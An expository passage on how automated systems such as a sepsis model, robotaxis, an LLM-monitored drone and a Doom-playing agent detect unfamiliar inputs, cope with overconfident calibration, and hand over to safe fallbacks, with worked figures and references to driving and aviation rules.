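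The model also had problems before the pandemic. Another study by Wong and colleagues covered 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.63 there, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The model was much less useful at Michigan, evidently because the hospital's ordinary patients differed from those in Epic's data or because the hospital defined sepsis differently from Epic.

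Sepsis usually develops over hours, so doctors and nurses had time to check the alerts. But even before covid, they had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and during the pandemic they got more alerts when they were already overworked. As with Waymo's remote staff, an unusual event increased the number of cases that needed a slower check.

### Which events become records

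Ten months before the NTSB adopted its report on the Hudson landing, AeroSafety World (2009) credited the crew's decision-making skill with having "turned a potential tragedy into a triumph". Sullenberger's reasons for avoiding an attempt he couldn't reverse suggest skill, and they would have been good reasons even if the landing had gone badly. But the outcome also depended on luck. Ferries were operating close by, and the first reached the aircraft about three minutes after it touched down. If he had turned back and just reached the runway, magazines would probably have praised that decision too.

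Praise for quick human decisions makes them look better than they are. Suppose people make quick guesses in 100 unfamiliar emergencies and half of the guesses work. If 20 of the 50 successes become well-known stories but only two of the failures do, because the people involved in the other failures died or prefer not to talk about them, then 91% of the stories are about guesses that worked. A reader who knew only these stories would greatly overestimate how often intuition works in such emergencies.

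For machines, the selection mostly runs the other way, toward failures. Since 2021 American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but nobody files a report when a robotaxi gets past a fallen tree without trouble. Waymo published its figure of 7,000 successful crossings only because other cars had got stuck. American school transport officials estimate that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a year, and hardly any of those cases lead to a federal investigation. There is good reason to look harder when Waymo's cars do it, though, because they share software, and a mistake by one is likely to recur in the others until somebody corrects it.

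Machine failures can also escape notice. Regulators learned only later that the Cruise car had dragged the woman. During 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, Uber's software may have misjudged many people crossing the road who were never in danger, and investigators had no reason to count those errors. Investigators also report many human failures, including those of the employee in Tempe and the Ford drivers. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who keeps the record and what prompts them to record an event.

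A fairer comparison would use situations chosen before anyone knows how they turn out. Encounters with school buses would allow this, because cameras on many buses film every approaching vehicle. Researchers could count how often human drivers and robotaxis meet a bus with its stop arms out, and calculate what share of each group drives past. They can't calculate that share from the two dozen violations in Austin, because the district's count doesn't include the times Waymo's cars stopped.

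## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over to a safer response

The Cruise robotaxi had time for a slower check before it pulled over, but its software classified the crash as an ordinary side impact, so nothing triggered one. Low confidence is an obvious but unreliable trigger for such a check, or for a fallback such as slowing down and stopping. Most classifiers attach a probability to every answer, but that probability can be very high for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

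### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of neural networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that goes on forever. From there on, the scores change at a constant rate, and the gap between the best and second-best scores keeps growing.

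With two classes whose scores differ by g, the network's confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%. If the input moves ten times as far out and the gap grows to 10, the confidence rises to 99.995%, although the input now resembles the training data even less. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes' scores rise at exactly the same rate, which would be unlikely in a trained network.

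The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a fixed number. Dividing by 2 reduces the gap of 10 to 5 and lowers the confidence to 99.3%, but an input twice as far out brings it back to 99.995%. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the answers for these distant inputs have high confidence. Some other networks do better, such as radial basis function networks, where each score depends on the input's distance from stored examples. Their confidence falls to that of a guess when an input is far from all of those examples.

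The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so it doesn't apply directly to camera images, though image networks also give confident answers to meaningless pictures. Hein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing confident answers to them. This also lowered confidence on unrelated kinds of pictures that were not in the training data, and accuracy on the original task hardly changed.

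### Calibration when the data shift

Most inputs change less drastically, as when a satellite photographs the same fields through cloud or a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers often measure how such changes affect confidence with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group a model's answers by stated confidence, as in the tests of Jev, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 15% of the time has an ECE of 0.75.

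Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite and aerial images, and tested classifiers built on 16 image networks. On clear images the classifiers were right 84% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because confidence was too high. That cloud covers the whole image, so an expert might do no better at naming what lies beneath, but would notice the cloud.

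Lehmann and colleagues conclude that withholding the least confident answers cannot eliminate the confidently wrong ones. Under the heaviest cloud, one of their two measures could hardly have shown otherwise, because it discards only 10% of the answers. If only 15% are right, even a perfect choice of what to discard raises accuracy to just 17%. The calibration results are stronger evidence. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging five classifiers made up for the damage. A more elaborate output layer roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

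Results are better for milder, real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a new scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. These findings are compatible with the satellite results. A new scanner alters an image much less than heavy cloud cover does, and the five classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues averaged all relied on the same frozen network, so they probably shared its mistakes.

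Good calibration under shift can also be partly accidental. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image networks were underconfident on familiar photographs. Shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled this underconfidence on unfamiliar photographs and lowered the ECE. Temperature scaling removed most of the underconfidence on familiar data, cutting one network's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But that underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of shift, and under severe corruption another of the networks had a higher ECE after scaling than before.

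A developer can't rely on tests on familiar data to pick the best calibration method. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ranked seven methods on one set of medical images and again on images from elsewhere. Across 30 such comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.06 and was never significantly positive. With only seven methods, any single comparison is a weak test, but the average would be well above zero if the rankings carried over well.

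### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

Instead of relying on confidence, a developer could train a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. It would have to learn from familiar examples alone, because nobody can collect examples of inputs they haven't thought of. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate as the number of familiar examples grows, whichever permitted kinds of unfamiliar input appear.

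The paper's first result is that detection isn't learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose a car's detector measures only an object's height, and objects of both kinds can be a metre tall. The detector should treat a metre-high object as familiar if unfamiliar objects are rare, and as unfamiliar if they are common. The training examples are all familiar, so they contain no information about how common unfamiliar objects are, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

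Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose the training sample contains no riders on horseback. Riders may belong to the familiar range but be so rare that none has turned up, or they may lie outside it. The sample is the same in both cases, so the detector treats riders the same and is wrong in one of them. A larger sample may settle the question for riders, but it will always leave it open for other things. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that removing the limit on complexity doesn't help.

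They also showed that detection works if every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known distance τ. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. But τ can't be determined from familiar data alone, so somebody has to know it or assume it.

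These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but they don't show that detectors usually fail. Many detectors do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar pictures are often clearly different from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere, so designers need different ones for different settings.

### The Simplex pattern

A system can avoid this problem by checking whether it can still get out of trouble, rather than whether the situation is unfamiliar. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex. A complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor hands over to the simple controller just before the machine leaves the set of states from which that controller could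 recover. In 2001 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

For a car whose simple controller only brakes, the monitor could hand over when

d ≤ v · Δt + v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the speed, Δt the time until the monitor's next check, and a the braking the car can count on. At 20 metres per second, with ten checks a second and braking of 6 m/s², the handover comes at about 35 metres. The complex controller may be a neural network that gives absurd commands on unfamiliar inputs, and the car will still stop in time.

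The guarantee depends on measuring d correctly, just as the path planner's collision check depended on its map. It also covers only dangers written into the monitor. For example, a delivery drone about to land on a burning roof may still have a normal height, speed and distance from obstacles.

### A fast alarm and a slow judge

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a two-stage monitor for dangers of this second kind.

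In the first, a small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with lists stored from earlier safe flights. If even the closest matches are too different, it raises an alarm. This is much like accepting only what lies within τ of a known example. The designers set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary scenes would exceed it. At ten checks a second, this would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average if the checks were independent. But successive scenes are usually so similar that false alarms would come in clusters.

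In the second stage, a large language model decides whether the anomaly requires a fallback and, if so, which of several prepared ones to use, such as landing in a field. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about text descriptions of air taxi flights, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models would probably do better.

A drone can't freeze in mid-air while a language model reasons, so the planner keeps the fallbacks within reach:

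1. It continually computes one path to the goal and one to each available fallback.
2. It makes all the fallback paths identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest the language model might take.
3. When the alarm sounds, the drone stays close enough to this shared stretch for every fallback to remain possible, which usually means slowing down.
4. When the answer arrives, the drone carries on or follows the chosen fallback path.

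Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights to test the planner. In every case, the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. It did so in 23% of cases with an earlier planner that ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that began looking for a path only after the alarm. These figures don't measure whether the fallback was a good choice.

They also depend on K, the maximum time allowed for an answer. The simulation assumed that an answer would take at most 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed the components for a real drone, the first stage needed about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The real drone used GPT-3.5 and diverted correctly in the demonstrations, but the guarantee fails if an answer takes longer than K. Sinha and colleagues suggest working out what the drone should do in that case.

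The alarm responds to novelty, whether or not the scene is dangerous. In simulated driving, one version compared camera images directly with stored ones and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. That share rose to 57% when the stored images came only from other routes, because unfamiliar streets also looked abnormal. Versions that compared written descriptions of the objects in view avoided this problem, since a new street contains mostly the same kinds of objects.

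*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot system that does more of the slow reasoning beforehand, identifying possible failures and suitable fallbacks so that after an alarm it only has to plan a safe path.

### Acting safely for every likely class

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, proposed a similar division of labour for a car's perception. A neural network quickly classifies an object from its appearance. If its confidence is too low and there is time, a slower reasoning process forms hypotheses and checks them by running further fast yes-or-no classifiers. For example, flowers tied to a bicycle frame might confuse the cyclist classifier. The slow process could use a flower classifier to identify them and conclude that a bicycle with flowers is still a bicycle. Salay and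 Czarnecki sketched this design but did not build it.

Their most useful suggestion is for when the car has no time to reason. The network passes on the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least α, and the car chooses an action that would be safe for all of them. Suppose the camera shows a person walking beside a bicycle, and the network gives "cyclist" 55%, "pedestrian" 40% and "car" 5%. The most probable class is wrong, but with α = 0.95 the set contains both cyclist and pedestrian, so the car might slow down and leave room for someone who could ride on or step sideways. If the probabilities are calibrated, the car's action is safe at least 95% of the time.

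This would have suited the test car in Tempe, whose software kept changing its classification of a woman with a bicycle. But one unsafe action in twenty is far too many for driving, and a much higher α would put nearly every class in the set. The guarantee also needs calibrated probabilities, which are hardest to get in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't cover an object that belongs to none of the listed classes. Salay and Czarnecki also note that sometimes no action is safe for every class in the set. For example, if an object in the road might be an empty carton or a concrete block, and a lorry is close behind, neither braking hard nor driving on is safe in both cases.

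### Deferral in a game that doesn't wait

*System Switch* (Bailo, October 2026) tested deferral in the shooting game Doom. A fast decision model of the same type as Jev received a text description of the game every half-second and chose a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or opening a door. A slower model, Qwen3.6, could reason in writing before it chose.

Bailo first used 600 saved situations, with a rule-based program's choice as the right answer. To measure how well confidence marked errors, he used the AUROC. This is the AUC from the loan tests, here the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). Five fast models were right 54% to 60% of the time, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. Bailo then passed the least confident 30% of answers to Qwen3.6, which was right 69% of the time by itself. For four of the five, he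 reports:

| Fast model | AUROC | Right alone | Right after deferring 30% | Gain over deferring a random 30% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | 15 |
| Laya, later version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | 5 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 |

The two most accurate models gained nothing from deferring by confidence. The 15-point gain for the model that benefited most is overstated, because Bailo picked that model using the same questions on which he measured the gain. When he used half of the games to choose the model and the share to defer, the gain on the other half was 13 points, or 8 with the options listed in random order.

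Even the best model's confidence was only a rough guide to whether it was right. Confidence was high for fights and doors, which the model usually got right, and low for exits and items, which it usually got wrong. Among situations of a single kind, the AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. Confidence is therefore good enough for deciding when to defer if some kinds of situation are much harder than others, but it would not help detect an unusual fight that needed a different response.

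Bailo then had the models play Doom. The game keeps running while the slow model works, whereas the grids used to test SOFAI stayed still while its slow solver worked. At two decisions a second, deferring 30% of them would mean a request every 1.7 seconds, and Qwen3.6 often took 10 seconds or more to respond. Bailo therefore called Qwen3.6 only when the fast model was repeatedly unsure or the player was making no progress. In most versions, Qwen3.6's plan then stayed in effect for a while.

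The player did not reach the exit in any of the 33 three-minute games, with or without the slow model. Lasting plans typically took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the picture they were based on. Plans helped the player open more doors, but so did a fixed rule that replaced the slow model's reasoning with the command "explore". The player died about twice as often under the rule, though with three games per version this could be chance.

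The slow model also lacked information it needed. The game's description showed whether a door was closed but not whether it was locked, and Bailo had told the model that some doors need keys. After 25 plans failed at a closed door, the model concluded in 17 cases that it needed a key and chose to open the door in only one. It could have found out whether a door was locked by trying it, but not by reasoning for longer.

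### Two seconds on a motorway

A car at 70 miles an hour travels 63 metres in two seconds. Roitman gives typical response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialized decision models and 0.5 to 5 seconds for language models that write out an answer. The car would travel at most about 2 metres while a specialized model responded, and between 16 and 156 metres while a language model did.

What matters most is what the car does while it waits. Suppose it detects something strange 100 metres ahead, needs two seconds to find out whether it is dangerous, and can brake at 7 m/s²:

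| During the two seconds | Total distance needed to stop | If the object is dangerous | Speed after two seconds if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 133 m | Hits it at about 48 mph | 70 mph |
| Brakes gently, at 4 m/s² | 93 m | Stops in time | 52 mph |
| Brakes fully | 70 m | Stops in time | 39 mph |

Gentle braking gives the car room to wait the two seconds, as slowing down does for Sinha's drone. But the traffic behind must then react to a car that has slowed by 18 miles an hour, possibly for a plastic bag. If only 80 metres were available, gentle braking would not be enough, and the car would have to brake fully before it knew what the object was.

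### What the rules require, and when stopping is dangerous

SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, distinguishes systems by who provides the fallback. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system itself must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. J3016 only defines these terms, but regulators have based requirements on them. The European Union's 2022 rules, for example, require fully automated vehicles to be able to reach such a condition by themselves.

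United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car signals the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², the gentle braking in the table. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds. The procedure therefore suits problems that the system detects early, such as the end of a mapped road. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

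Aircraft can't stop in midair, so the crew must keep a fallback within reach for the whole flight, much as Sinha's planner does. American rules normally require a twin-engined airliner to stay within an hour's flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport, though airlines can get approval for longer distances. For aircraft with software too complex to verify fully, the standards body ASTM has published F3269, a recommended practice that describes a version of the Simplex pattern. It is binding only where a regulator adopts it.

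On the ground, stopping is usually safe, but not on a level crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of an ambulance. In November 1996, a lorry caught fire on a shuttle train in the Channel Tunnel. The rule for a fire was to drive on and fight it outside the tunnel, but a warning light also indicated that a piece of equipment might derail the train, and the rule for that was to stop. The driver stopped deep inside the tunnel, in thick smoke. Everyone survived, but each rule made sense only if the other problem didn't occur at the same time.

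J3016 allows for this by letting the minimal risk condition vary with the circumstances, from stopping in the lane to pulling off the road. But safer stopping places are often harder to reach. To cross two lanes to a hard shoulder, a car has to find gaps in the traffic, possibly using the same sensors and software whose failure forced it to stop. Stopping in the lane relies much less on them, but it leaves the car where other drivers may hit it.
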